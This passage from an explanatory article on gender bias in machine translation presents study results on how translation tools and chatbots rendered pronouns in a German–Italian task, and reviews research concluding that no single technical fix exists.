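| Masculine form, including generics | 17.7% | 0% |
| Pronoun left out | 33.9% | 16.0% |
| German word kept | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| New neutral ending, such as "ə" | 0% | 13.8% |
| Neutral rewording | 0% | 9.3% |

The translation programs switched between masculine and feminine for the same person. When the chatbots chose a gender, they consistently used the feminine, perhaps because of the name Delia and the love scene with a woman called Ava. All but one of the students had prompted for inclusive or gender-appropriate language, so the chatbots often failed to follow the instruction. They sometimes overapplied it, adding a neutral ending to "amanti" (lovers), which already covers everyone. They also invented pronouns such as "ley", a cross between Italian "lei" (she)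 and German "dey".

The two groups translated different passages, and the sample is small, so the columns can't be compared precisely. The results would also differ in English. Leaving out the pronoun is normal in Italian but usually impossible in English, and "they" would replace all the invented endings. Eleven of the twelve machine translations treated Delia's possessive "deren" as plural, giving the Italian for several people's posture. That error would disappear in English, because "their posture" is right under either reading.

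However, the tendency to infer "she" from a character's name or romantic relationship could carry over to English. A translator of such a text would benefit from stating the character's pronouns in the prompt and then checking every pronoun in the translation.

### Is there a simple fix?

In 2014 Schiebinger described a workshop at Harvard where she had told experts from Google and elsewhere about the problem of wrong pronouns. After about 20 minutes they said, "We can fix that!" Savoldi and colleagues revisit this promise in their review and conclude that no simple technical fix exists. Of the 133 papers, 51 proposed a remedy, but none was clearly the best. Researchers had retrained models on balanced data, rewritten finished translations and tried different prompts. They usually tested each remedy on its own kind of problem and in a few well-studied languages.

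Besides pointing to immature technology, some researchers argue that no solution can be final, because bias comes from unequal societies and changes along with language. People also disagree about what a fair translation is. One user may want "they" for every person whose gender is unknown, while another finds it confusing. A program could learn each user's preferences, but it might then have to store sensitive information about gender.

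The conclusion is a convincing warning against relying on a single remedy, but it would be too pessimistic if applied to each part of the problem. Google's rewriting nearly eliminated unsupported choices in the short sentences it was built for, and giving models the surrounding text removed most of the errors caused by translating sentences separately. Neither remedy required agreement about what an unbiased society looks like. Most of the papers in the review also studied translation from English, where a remedy has to change many more words than "he" and "she".

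The remaining problem for Spanish and Catalan is partly technical. A program has to recognise when the text leaves a person's gender open, and better models can help with that. Someone still has to decide whether the English reader should then see "they", a choice of versions or a question, and the right choice for a hotel review may be wrong for a witness statement.
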